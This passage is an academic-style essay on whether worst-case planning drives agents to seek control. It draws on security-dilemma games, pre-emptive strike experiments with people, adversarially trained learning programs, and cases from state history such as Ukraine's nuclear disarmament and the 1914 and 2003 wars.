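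| Highest chance that the rival attacks | Rival doesn't react | Rival always strikes back |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Holds back (3.2) | Holds back (3.2) |
| 0.4 | Attacks (2.6) | Fortifies (2.5) |
| 0.6 | Fortifies (2.5) | Fortifies (2.5) |
| 1 | Fortifies (2.5) | Fortifies (2.5) |

If the rival always strikes back, attacking guarantees only 2, so the agent never attacks while it has the fort. If the agent's restraint also calmed the rival, lowering the highest chance from 0.4 to 0.3, holding back would guarantee 2.8 and the agent would do without the fort.

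Adding other agents to the model set doesn't always favour restraint, though. The agent may be unsure whether its rival is fearful or greedy. A fearful rival strikes back when attacked but otherwise leaves the agent alone, while a greedy one attacks anyone who holds back. Jervis describes how Britain treated Hitler's Germany as if it had only limited and legitimate grievances, and so helped bring about the disaster it wanted to avoid. A worst-case agent evaluates restraint as if the rival were greedy, and attack as if the rival were fearful. Holding back then guarantees 0 and attacking guarantees 2, as in the original game, so the agent would again fortify if it could and attack if it couldn't.

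Glaser argues that states should not assume the worst under uncertainty, because doing so can support overly competitive and provocative policies. Scholars dispute how far states assume the worst in practice. Eichberger and colleagues find that a player becomes less responsive to its rival's behaviour as ambiguity grows. In the extreme case, a worst-case player may not take part in a gradual spiral. It would adopt its most guarded policy at the start and change it only if a rival's move, friendly or hostile, ruled out a possibility it had considered.

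An agent can also make a rival safer, an option it lacks in a game against nature. Jervis recalls that some American analysts around 1960 thought both sides would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better. In the game, suppose the rival also plans for the worst and can fortify for 2.5. It will never attack if it can't rule out being attacked. An agent that knew this could leave attacks by the rival out of its model set, hold back and receive 4.

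## Experiments with people and with trained programs

In the games about the security dilemma, whether a player attacked depended on how it treated the chance of being attacked. Psychologists have tested what people do in that position in a real-money game where nobody gains by attacking a peaceful opponent.

### The pre-emptive strike game

The game comes from *Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013). Two strangers sit at separate computers. Each starts with 1,500 yen and has one minute in which they can press a red button. If neither presses, both keep their money. A player who presses pays 100 yen, and the other player loses 1,000. The first press also disables the other player's button, so the victim can't retaliate.

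| | Other player waits | Other player presses |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1,500 | 500 |
| Press | 1,400 | 1,400 if faster, 500 if slower |

Waiting pays best as long as the other player also waits, yet half of the players pressed their button. In another condition, only one of the two players had a button and so had nothing to fear. Only 1 out of 26 of these players pressed it. Simunovic and colleagues conclude that the attackers acted out of fear, not spite, because a spiteful player would have pressed in both conditions. Simunovic's thesis, *The Preemptive Strike Game*, describes pressing the button as a way to destroy a potential enemy's power to attack, which makes it a clear case of removing options.

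It is harder to tell which decision rule the attackers followed. Let $c$ be what an attacker pays, $d$ what a victim loses and $q$ the chance that the other player presses. If two players who both press are equally likely to be faster, an expected-utility player does better to press when

$$q>\frac{2c}{c+d}.$$

With these payoffs, pressing has the higher expected payoff if the chance that the other player will press is above 18 per cent. Half of the players pressed, so someone who guessed that correctly would expect 1,175 yen from pressing and 1,000 from waiting. Simunovic writes that players had no reasonable expectation that the other would want to attack. That is true if they looked only at the payoffs, but anyone who foresaw how nervous the others would be had a good reason to press.

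A worst-case player that couldn't limit the chance of an attack would also press, provided it was sure it had some chance of being faster. If it wasn't sure of that, pressing and waiting would both guarantee 500 yen, and it would have no reason to prefer either. Both decision rules can therefore lead to an attack in this game, so we can't tell from the attacks alone which rule people use.

### How often people attack

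Later experiments used different stakes. Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016), in *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, compared individuals with groups of three. Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi (2017), in *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression*, looked again at fear and spite. Kawada, Nagasawa and colleagues (2019), in *Vasopressin enhances human preemptive strike in both males and females*, gave some players a nasal spray of vasopressin, a hormone linked to territorial defence in animals, and the others one of salt water. The table covers only games between two individuals who did not receive the hormone.

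| Experiment | Players | Attacker pays | Victim loses | Break-even chance of attack | Share that attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simunovic and colleagues | 32 | 100 of 1,500 yen | 1,000 | 18% | 50% |
| Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi | 176 | 100 of 1,000 yen | 500 | 33% | 19% |
| Mifune and colleagues | 50 | 100 of 500 yen | 400 | 40% | 42% |
| Kawada and colleagues | 64 | 700 of 3,000 yen | 2,500 | 44% | 14% |

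The share that did not attack therefore ranged from half to 86 per cent. Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi suggest that fewer people attacked in their version because an attack did less damage. The bottom row doesn't fit that explanation very well, since victims there lost five sixths of the money and people attacked least. The experiments also differed in their time limits and in how they recruited players, so comparisons between rows are weak evidence about why attack rates differ.

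The rows show when attacking out of fear reduced expected earnings. In the 2017 experiment, a player facing a randomly chosen opponent could expect about 904 yen by waiting and about 861 by attacking. In the bottom row, the figures were about 2,650 and 2,170. People who attacked in these two experiments either expected more attacks than occurred or gave the bad outcome more weight than its probability justified. They were a fairly small minority, though vasopressin raised their share from 14 to 31 per cent.

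Players' answers afterwards also support fear as the main motive. On a scale from 1 to 7, attackers in the 2017 experiment rated their worry about a faster opponent at 5.5 on average, compared with 3.7 among those who waited. Of the 176 players, 157 said they would be happier if both waited than if they attacked successfully, and only 5, all of them attackers, said the reverse. Of the other 29 attackers, 17 preferred that both wait and 12 had no preference.

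The evidence against spite is less clear in a Chinese experiment with 140 students. Liu, Song and Li (2022), in *The Emotional Mechanisms of Interpersonal Preemptive Behavior*, found that 57 per cent attacked an opponent who could attack them, and 32 per cent attacked one who could not. The instructions may have raised the second figure by suggesting a threat where none existed. They asked players to protect their capital and described the attack button as a way to stop the other player from causing a loss. The difference of 24 percentage points is probably a better measure of fear than the 57 per cent.

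### Groups and nationalities

Mifune and colleagues expected people to attack groups more than individuals, because earlier research had found that people see groups as more competitive. Their 399 participants formed 200 deciding parties, each either one person or a group of three. Each party had five minutes to decide, and group members could talk in private. The attack rates below follow from the statistical tests they report.

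| Who decides | Facing an individual | Facing a group of three |
|---|---|---|
| An individual | 42% | 34% |
| A group of three | 72% | 44% |

The groups that faced a single person attacked most, even though they outnumbered their opponent. Mifune and colleagues offer two possible reasons. A group could lose 1,200 yen in total and its opponent only 400, though each member's own loss was the same as in the other conditions. The groups may also have feared, wrongly, that a lone opponent would be frightened enough to strike first, as in the Hobbesian trap.

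Group membership alone seems to matter less. Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi grouped players by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, and 19.3 per cent attacked whether or not the opponent shared their preference. In *Preemptive Strikes or not* (Song, 2023), the threat of being attacked raised fear among Chinese students in all three experiments with groups, but it led to more attacks only in the two that gave the groups features of real ones, such as punishment or a leader.

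Real national rivalries had a larger effect in some countries. In *War or Peace?* (Jing, Gries and colleagues, 2017), 115 American, 106 Chinese and 99 Japanese students played against opponents from all three countries. The Chinese students' attack rate was 20 percentage points higher against Japanese opponents than against other Chinese, and the Japanese students' rate was 25 points higher against Chinese opponents than against other Japanese. Both groups also attacked Americans more often than they attacked their compatriots, by 12 and 11 points respectively. The Americans attacked all three nationalities at about the same rate.

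The players also said how many of their opponents they expected to attack. The Americans' average answer was about half. The Chinese students expected 34 per cent of other Chinese to attack and about 45 per cent of foreigners, while the Japanese students' answers ranged from 56 to 62 per cent. The break-even chance in this version was between 18 and 25 per cent, depending on the country. An expected-utility player with any of these average beliefs would have attacked, so planning for the worst isn't needed to explain these attacks either.

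Information could also change people's behaviour. Jing and colleagues had 127 American adults watch one of two television interviews about trade with China. Those who saw the more positive interview attacked Chinese opponents less often, but their behaviour towards Japanese opponents did not change in the same way. The interview couldn't rule out an attack, so responding to it fits an expected-utility player better than a strict worst-case player.

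### Ways to be safe without attacking

In the basic game, the red button is the only protection, so experimenters can't tell whether a player who presses it wants power over the opponent or only safety. Several have therefore added a second button.

Jing and colleagues let anyone who had pressed the red button switch to a blue one, which cost both players the same small amount but spared the opponent the large loss. Most attackers in every country switched. Only 15 per cent of all the Chinese students stayed with the red button against Japanese opponents, and 24 per cent of the Japanese students did so against Chinese opponents.

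Liu and colleagues offered both buttons at the start of a second game. The blue one cost each player 10 coins and disabled further attacks.

| Choice in the second game | Opponent can attack | Opponent can't attack |
|---|---|---|
| Red button | 13% | 17% |
| Blue button | 46% | 11% |
| Wait | 41% | 72% |

When the opponent could attack, 59 per cent pressed one of the buttons, almost the same share as pressed the red button in the first game. Most of them now chose the blue button, which did little harm. Both buttons cost the person pressing them 10 coins, so a player who cared only about money would have had little reason to prefer either. The preference for blue probably came from concern for the other person. Neither decision rule includes that concern unless it is part of the agent's payoff.

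The blue button still removes the opponent's option to attack. The experiment shows that people often choose a gentle form of control over a harmful one when the gentle one costs them no more, but it doesn't show whether they would choose to reduce their own exposure to attack instead.

Kashihara and Shimizu (2024) came closer to testing that with 1,153 Japanese participants. Each started with 500 points and could attack, defend or do neither. Attacking or defending used up 100 of the player's own points. An attack took 400 points from the opponent, while a defence blocked any attack. Kashihara and Shimizu also removed the race to press first, so attacking no longer stopped the other player from attacking.

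| Choice | Points if the other player attacks | Points if the other player doesn't | Chosen against a Japanese opponent | Chosen against an immigrant opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0 | 400 | 13.6% | 13.0% |
| Defend | 400 | 400 | 41.5% | 47.8% |
| Do neither | 100 | 500 | 44.9% | 39.2% |

Kashihara and Shimizu predicted that people would defend themselves more against immigrants. The difference was in that direction but didn't meet the standard of significance they had set in advance.

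Only about 13 per cent of the participants attacked, and many defended even though this lowered their expected score. Defending gives a higher average than neither attacking nor defending only if the chance of an attack is above 25 per cent. At the observed rate, a player who did neither could expect about 447 points, while defending always gave 400. A player who plans for the worst case would still defend, because 400 is the highest score a player can guarantee.

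This is some evidence that people pay extra to reduce their exposure, but the participants may instead have expected more attacks than there were, or disliked risk. The stakes were also tiny, since 100 points were worth 20 yen.

In this version of the experiment, attacking doesn't make the attacker any safer, so fear can't be a reason to attack. This separates fear from spite well, as Kashihara and Shimizu intended, but it also removes the choice between disarming an opponent and shielding oneself. The experiment therefore can't show whether people prefer defence to control.

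People can also reduce their exposure by leaving. In *Fight or flight?*, a conference abstract about two experiments, three attackers faced three defenders, each with 20 units of resources. Defenders could pay to leave before the attack or stay and spend resources on defense. More of them stayed when leaving was expensive or when they had already defended successfully. But some stayed even when leaving was clearly the most profitable choice, and they were most likely to do so when others in their group couldn't leave. Loyalty can therefore keep people exposed to a danger they could escape. The defenders couldn't attack first, so the experiments don't compare withdrawal with control.

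### A choice the experiments leave out

A direct test would keep the original game, in which an attack disarms the opponent, and add a shield that blocks attacks and harms nobody. Experimenters would have to choose the shield's price carefully, because if it cost less than the 100 yen for an attack, a self-interested player would never attack, whichever rule it followed.

Suppose the shield costs 400 yen and, if both players attack, each is equally likely to be faster. The expected-utility player in the table thinks there is a 50% chance that the opponent will attack. The worst-case player can't put any limit on that chance.

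| Choice | Expected-utility player | Worst-case player |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1,000 | 500 |
| Attack | 1,175 | 950 |
| Buy the shield | 1,100 | 1,100 |

The expected-utility player would attack and the worst-case player would buy the shield. They would choose differently at any shield price between 325 and 550 yen, and above 550 yen both would attack. None of the experiments described here offered this choice, so they can't show whether frightened people prefer control when they could protect themselves in another way.

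The pre-emptive strike game also leaves out most of what follows an attack between people who know each other. It lasts one round, and the victim can't retaliate or warn others. The attacker gains no lasting power over anyone. Both players have the weapon from the start, so neither has to decide whether to acquire one.

Abbink (2019) describes an experiment that includes the last of these decisions. In each round, two players could spend money on weapons, and the one with more could pay to strike. A strike destroyed almost all of the victim's earning power and ability to strike back. A balance of power helped keep the peace, and deterrence worked better when players couldn't see each other's weapons. Mutually beneficial trade made confrontation less likely but didn't necessarily prevent an arms race. People may therefore keep acquiring means of control even when they have less reason to use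 them, just as the farmer who stopped using her unreliable pump would still have paid for a second one.

### Training programs against an adversary

An experimenter can choose a program's decision rule instead of having to guess it. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto and colleagues (2017) trained one program to control a simulated robot, such as a hopping leg, while an opposing program pushed the robot to make it fail.

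They trained the two programs in turn. They first kept the pushing program fixed while the controller learned to earn more reward, then kept the controller fixed while the pushing program learned to reduce that reward. They repeated this many times. If $\mu$ is the controller's policy and $\nu$ the pushing program's, the aim is to find

$$\max_{\mu}\ \min_{\nu}\ E\left[\sum_t r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the controller's reward at step $t$. This is the same order of maximum and minimum as in the worst-case rule, although training only approximates it.

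The controllers trained this way performed better than ordinary ones when Pinto and colleagues changed the robot's mass or the friction of the ground. The pushes during training had stood in for differences between the simulation and the test conditions. Pinto and colleagues also limited how hard the second program could push, which serves the same purpose as a limit on nature's model set.

A robot in these simulations can learn a steadier gait but has no action that would stop the pushes. Like the pond example, the training therefore shows that planning against an opponent can change how an agent uses the controls it already has, but it doesn't test whether the agent would acquire new ones.

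The same limit applies to a recent test of infra-Bayesian theory, in which an agent holds hypotheses that describe only part of the world and assumes the worst about the rest. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) compares such agents with ordinary learning programs and reports that they are more robust in the worst case. Its decision problems are stateless, so an action affects the present payoff but not the situation the agent faces next. An agent can't drill a well in one round and use the water in another, or burn fuel now to keep others from using it later. The test therefore can't settle whether such an agent would destroy resources.

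### Programs that assume a hostile partner

Games with several learning programs come closer to the question, because one program can get in another's way. Littman (2001), in *Friend-or-Foe Q-learning in General-Sum Games*, compared two assumptions that a program could make about its partner. The program learns a number $Q(s,a,b)$ for the total reward it can expect from state $s$ if it takes action $a$ and its partner takes action $b$. It then needs a value for each state it might reach, and the two assumptions give different values:

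$$V_{\text{friend}}(s)=\max_{a,b}Q(s,a,b),\qquad V_{\text{foe}}(s)=\max_{\pi}\min_b\sum_a\pi(a)\,Q(s,a,b).$$

Here $\pi(a)$ is the probability that the program takes action $a$. A program that assumes its partner is a friend expects the partner to choose whatever helps the program most. A program that assumes its partner is a foe expects the partner to choose whatever hurts the program most, even if that also hurts the partner. The foe version is therefore a worst-case agent, with another program in the role of nature.

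*Correlated Q-Learning* (Greenwald and Hall, 2003) compared these and other methods in small grid games, where two programs move at the same time and collide if they try to enter the same square. In one game, two programs that each treated the other as a foe avoided collisions but never reached their goals. Two programs that each treated the other as a friend kept colliding, because each acted as if the other would give way. In the other grid games, programs that treated the other as a foe did reach a goal.

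The programs that never reached their goals kept out of each other's way, but they had no action that would have permanently shut the other program out. A simpler example shows what such an action could change. Suppose two programs each have the goal of passing through a door that is too narrow for both. Passing through earns 10 points, and a collision loses 1 point and leaves both outside. One of the programs can also give up 3 points to lock the other in a side room before it goes through.

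| Choice | Partner enters | Partner stays back | Lowest payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter | −1 | 10 | −1 |
| Stay back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lock the partner in, then enter | 7 | 7 | 7 |

A program that assumes its partner is a foe stays back when there is no lock, but locks the partner in when there is one. An expected-utility program would use the lock only if it thought the partner had more than about a 27 per cent chance of entering. If there were also a longer route worth 8 that the partner couldn't block, both programs would prefer it to the lock, and the program that assumes a foe would always take it.

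Neither the robot simulations nor the grid games gave programs resources to gather or a lasting way to disable a partner, so these experiments didn't measure whether training for the worst case makes a program seek more control when it can choose between the lock and the longer way round.

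## Whether states have acted on the worst case

Unlike the programs in those experiments, states can gather resources and permanently disable a rival. States also leave records of what they feared. If worst-case planning leads agents to seek control, and states do plan for the worst, history should contain examples of states seeking control for that reason. Scholars of international relations disagree about whether states plan this way.

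### Possibility and probability

The dispute is mainly among realists, who hold that states compete for security or power because no authority above them can protect them. In *Dueling Realisms*, Brooks (1997) divides realists into two groups. Neorealists, who follow the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, think on Brooks's reading that the mere possibility of attack shapes what states do. The others, whom he calls postclassical realists, think states respond to how probable an attack is.

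If the chance that a neighbour will attack falls from 20 per cent to 2, a postclassical state might shrink its army and invest the savings in its economy. A neorealist state would keep its army because an attack is still possible. Brooks adds that neorealist states put immediate military security ahead of long-term wealth whenever the two conflict, even though wealth pays for future armies.

Neorealists argue for assuming the worst because war can destroy a state, nobody can be certain of another state's intentions, and a state's own defences are its only real assurance. Brooks replies that a rational state could accept all three points and still weigh probabilities. He thinks most of neorealism's predictions come from the worst-case assumption, more than from the lack of a world government.

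He suggests that neorealist states may be following minimax, choosing the option with the smallest maximum loss. That would make them worst-case agents with a very wide model set. But he also considers prospect theory, a psychological theory in which people weigh losses more heavily than gains and exaggerate rare, dramatic dangers. Such people would value cutting the risk of a catastrophe from 10 per cent to zero far more than cutting it from 20 per cent to 10. They could look like worst-case planners while still responding to probabilities.

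In *Fear in International Politics* (2008), the political scientist Shiping Tang similarly distinguished two positions on how a state should handle uncertainty about others' intentions. Offensive realists say it should assume the worst. Their opponents say it shouldn't always do so, and that states can make their intentions clearer to one another. Tang argued that neither position follows from the theories' other assumptions, so each theory has to adopt one position or the other as a premise.

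### Mearsheimer's argument for assuming the worst

John Mearsheimer, the best-known offensive realist, argues in the interview *Conversations in International Relations* (2006) that the best way for a state to survive is to be so powerful that no other state dares attack it. He reasons that every state has some ability to attack, and no leader can know what another state will want years from now. A state in trouble also has nobody to call, which he names the "911 problem" after the American emergency number. He accepts that states seeking this much power sometimes miss chances for peace, but thinks they have no choice.

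In a seminar described by the think tank CNAS (2012), he played the part of China and gave the argument for control in almost pure form. He argued that since China can't be certain of American intentions and remembers Japan's past invasions, it should want to dominate Asia as the United States has dominated the Western Hemisphere.

Yet Mearsheimer's states don't plan for the worst in everything. In *Reckless States and Realism* (2009), he writes that a rational state compares strategies by how likely they are to succeed and what it stands to gain and lose. Interviewers asked him whether his logic justified a preventive war against Iraq. He answered that he would gladly take away every other country's nuclear weapons if it were easy, but that he had preferred containing Iraq, even if that meant living with Iraqi nuclear weapons, because he expected the war to be a disaster. He assumes the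 worst about rivals' future intentions but weighs probabilities when choosing a response. Fear therefore gives his states a stronger reason to want control, but they may still decide against seeking it if they expect to lose too much.

He also points out that Waltz never assumed states are rational. Waltz expected many to behave foolishly and the international system to punish them for it. A state that neglects its defences therefore refutes Waltz only if it goes unpunished, and the punishment may take decades to arrive.

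### Germany, Japan and the trade blocs

Brooks compares the predictions of neorealists and postclassical realists in three cases. After the Soviet Union collapsed, neorealists expected Germany and Japan to become great military powers again, in case the United States one day tried to coerce them. Postclassical realists expected both to stay as they were, since American coercion was unlikely and an arms build-up would endanger their export markets. When Brooks wrote, German defence spending had fallen every year since 1990, Japan had approved cuts, and both had reaffirmed their alliances with Washington.

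Germany and Japan have since begun to rearm, but not against the United States. Days after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Germany announced a special fund of 100 billion euros for its armed forces. That December, Japan announced a plan to raise its security spending to 2 per cent of national income by 2027, mainly because of China and North Korea. A Russian attack on Europe had been possible all along, but German policy changed when an attack began to look more likely, as Brooks's postclassical realists would expect.

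Waltz attributed the low military spending of the 1990s to nuclear weapons, which he said make a state safe cheaply. Brooks objects that Germany and Japan had none, but both were under American nuclear protection, which weakens the objection. A worst-case planner in either country might also have kept the American alliance, because leaving it could have meant facing Russia or China alone.

Brooks's trade case concerns developing countries. Waltz held that states don't willingly become more dependent on others, so neorealists expected little economic cooperation between military rivals. By 1997, however, rivals had joined the same trade blocs in South America, Central America and South-East Asia. Brazil and Argentina belonged to Mercosur, and Peru and Ecuador, which had recently fought each other, belonged to the Andean Pact. All four blocs Brooks discusses still exist in some form, but they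 haven't removed the danger of fighting between members. Peru and Ecuador settled their border in 1998, but Thailand and Cambodia, both in the South-East Asian bloc, fought in 2025.

Brooks takes this as evidence that states accept some risk in return for growth. But one of the benefits he lists is that a bloc gives its members other customers if Europe or North America shuts out their goods. Joining makes a country more exposed to its neighbours but less exposed to those large markets, so a state that planned for the worst case could also have joined if it feared losing those markets more than it feared relying on its neighbours.

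### Ukraine's nuclear weapons

When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had almost 4,000 nuclear weapons on its soil. By May 1992 it had sent the smaller, tactical ones to Russia, which left 1,656 strategic weapons. *The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent* (Mearsheimer, 1993) argued that Ukraine should keep these and predicted that it would. Mearsheimer reasoned that Russia was about three times as powerful, so a conventional army couldn't stop it, and that no Western country would offer a serious security guarantee. He listed Crimea among the likely disputes and noted that some Russians rejected the idea of an independent Ukraine.

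According to Brooks, Steven Miller replied in *The Case Against a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent* that the weapons would be expensive to maintain and that Ukraine would lose aid and trade by keeping them. The United States pledged over $900 million, Russia offered to forgive billions in oil and gas debts, and Ukraine gave up the weapons. The last warheads left in June 1996. Brooks calls the decision a marked anomaly for neorealism.

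Ukraine's motives are less clear than this suggests. Sinovets and Budjeryn, who worked from Ukrainian and American archives, found that American leaders assumed Ukraine wanted a deterrent against Russia, while Ukraine's position had developed into a claim that it rightfully owned the weapons. But Ukraine did not simply trust Russia either. *Ukraine's Nuclear Backlash* (Blair, 1993) describes how the plotters of the August 1991 coup in Moscow sent a general to Kyiv to threaten to send in the army. Ukraine soon began hedging its promise to disarm, and it built up a large conventional force.

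In a 1994 memorandum, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022. Mearsheimer had wrongly predicted what Ukraine would do, but he was right about the danger it faced, so the invasion is relevant to his advice. ThinkScotland's *Is Prof. Mearsheimer being proven right about nuclear deterrence?* (2023) blames the agreement to disarm for the worst war in Europe since 1945. Budjeryn's *Was Ukraine's Nuclear Disarmament a Blunder?* (2016), published before the full invasion, condemns Russia's breach of its promises but calls the usual story of Ukraine's disarmament facile and missing important facts.

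Ukraine didn't have a working nuclear deterrent. Mearsheimer himself reported that it apparently couldn't launch the weapons, though it may have controlled the bombers and was developing its own command system. If Ukraine had kept the arsenal, Russia would have had a reason to strike before that system worked. The payoffs below are illustrative.

| Ukraine's choice | Russia leaves it alone | Russia attacks |
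|---|---|---|
| Keep the weapons | 4 | −12 |
| Give them up | 8 | −10 |

A worst-case planner that couldn't rule out an attack in either row would give up the weapons, because its worst outcome would then be −10 rather than −12. If it were sure the weapons would deter Russia, it would keep them, because that would guarantee 4. An expected-utility planner equally sure of deterrence would still give them up if it put the chance of a later invasion below about 22 per cent.

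Mearsheimer's prediction therefore depended on more than worst-case reasoning. He expected Russia to consider a preventive strike but thought the military risks would deter it. That is a judgement about probability, and he made one only for the option he favoured. Ukraine's decision doesn't fit his version of the theory, but it doesn't show that Ukraine ignored the worst case.

The causes of the war are also in dispute. Mearsheimer (2014), in *Why the Ukraine Crisis Is the West's Fault*, mainly blames the United States and its European allies. He had warned in 1993 that extending NATO's protection to Ukraine would enrage Russia. On this view, fear drove Russia to take control of a neighbour. His critics see an imperial motive, and cite Vladimir Putin's 2021 essay claiming that Russians and Ukrainians are one people. If the critics are right, the invasion is poor evidence about what frightened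 states do.

### Striking first in 1914 and 2003

Before the First World War, German leaders feared that Germany would soon be unable to win a war. Russia expected to complete a large military programme by about 1917. According to the later recollection of the foreign minister, Gottlieb von Jagow, the chief of the general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told him in the spring of 1914 that Germany should fight a preventive war while it still had a chance of winning. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, later said that the First World War had been, in a sense, a preventive war.

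This looks like worst-case planning, since nobody knew whether Russia would attack once it was ready. But Germany's war plan required a quick victory over France before Russia could use its full strength. If the plan failed, Germany would face a long war on two fronts, and Moltke had warned the Kaiser years earlier that a future war would be long and exhausting. A consistent worst-case planner would have compared that outcome with the worst outcome of waiting, but Germany's leaders seem to have been much more pessimistic about peace than about war.

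Historians disagree about whether fear was the main motive. Fritz Fischer argued in 1961 that Germany's leaders accepted the risk of a general war because they wanted Germany to be a dominant power. Christopher Clark, in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), spreads responsibility among several governments that misjudged one another. Bethmann Hollweg and Jagow also had reasons to present the war as defensive once it had gone badly, so we can't tell from the quotations how much of the decision came from fear and how much from ambition.

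In his 2006 book *The One Percent Doctrine*, the journalist Ron Suskind reported that the American vice-president, Dick Cheney, set out an explicit rule in November 2001 that if there was a 1 per cent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda to get a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were certain. Suskind argues that the same thinking shaped the decision to invade Iraq in 2003.

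Suppose a nuclear attack would do damage worth 1,000 and the government could prevent it completely. An expected-utility planner who thought the chance of attack was 1 per cent would pay up to 10 to prevent it. The doctrine treats that chance as a certainty, so a government following it would pay up to 1,000. It would also have to treat a 1 per cent chance that an invasion would lead to years of insurgency as certain. Mearsheimer says the Iraq war's supporters instead believed they had found a way to win quickly and cheaply, and that Iran and North Korea would then give in out of fear. He thinks the invasion made both countries try harder to get nuclear weapons. Inspectors found no stockpiles of banned weapons in Iraq.

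Here too, scholars disagree about motives. Melvyn Leffler's *Confronting Saddam Hussein* (2023) gives a large role to officials' fear of another attack after September 2001 and to their confidence in American power. Ahsan Butt argued in 2019 that the government mainly wanted to demonstrate that power to the rest of the world. If Butt is right, the worst case served more to justify the invasion than to motivate it.

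In both 1914 and 2003, planners argued against restraint by citing its worst case, but didn't apply the same test to war. The farmer in an earlier example overvalued her welded gate in the same way, by leaving the neighbour's response out of her models. These cases show that worst-case arguments can help people justify taking control, but they are weaker evidence of what a state would do if it judged every option by its worst outcome.

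### Reassurance and neutrality

Mikhail Gorbachev took the opposite course in December 1988, when he announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by half a million men and withdraw tank divisions from Eastern Europe. Mearsheimer's interviewers argue that Gorbachev had come to understand why Soviet forces frightened the West, and removed the ones best suited to a surprise attack. Western governments suspected a trick at first, but found that harder to believe as the cuts went on.

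Mearsheimer replies that the West relaxed because the Soviet Union was collapsing, and that Gorbachev never managed to prove his intentions. The timing counts somewhat against this explanation. Ronald Reagan said in Moscow in May 1988 that he no longer regarded the Soviet Union as an "evil empire", more than a year before the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell. But the Soviet economy was already plainly weak by then, so both explanations may be partly true.

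Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that a state usually has to make itself more vulnerable to prove that it is peaceful. He finds that this is no easier in what Jervis called the doubly safe situation, where defence has the advantage and can be told apart from attack. Every state then has reason to buy defensive weapons, so buying them reveals little about a state's motives, and only large concessions are convincing. Montgomery thinks a state can show its motives without endangering itself only if attack and defence can be told apart and neither has the advantage.

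Gorbachev could make large concessions partly because he kept a vast nuclear arsenal, which limited how badly things could go if the West took advantage of them, so a worst-case planner could have made the same concessions. Ukraine had no comparable protection once its nuclear weapons were gone.

Finland, which shares a border of about 1,300 kilometres with Russia, tried neutrality after losing two wars to the Soviet Union in the 1940s. In 1948 it signed a treaty promising to resist any attack on the Soviet Union through Finnish territory, and it stayed out of NATO while keeping a conscript army. This policy gave Moscow less reason to fear Finland and made an invasion harder, but it also gave Moscow some influence over Finnish politics. Historians still argue about whether Finnish leaders conceded more than they had to. Finland joined NATO in 2023, after the invasion of Ukraine had made neutrality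 look less safe.

States have more reason to seek control than many other agents that plan for the worst, because they have fewer safe alternatives. Finland feared Russia but couldn't move away, as a farmer who distrusts her neighbour can. It could reduce its exposure only by arming, finding allies or deferring to Russia, and each of these had drawbacks. The history of states is therefore likely to overstate how often such planning would lead to control where an agent can leave.
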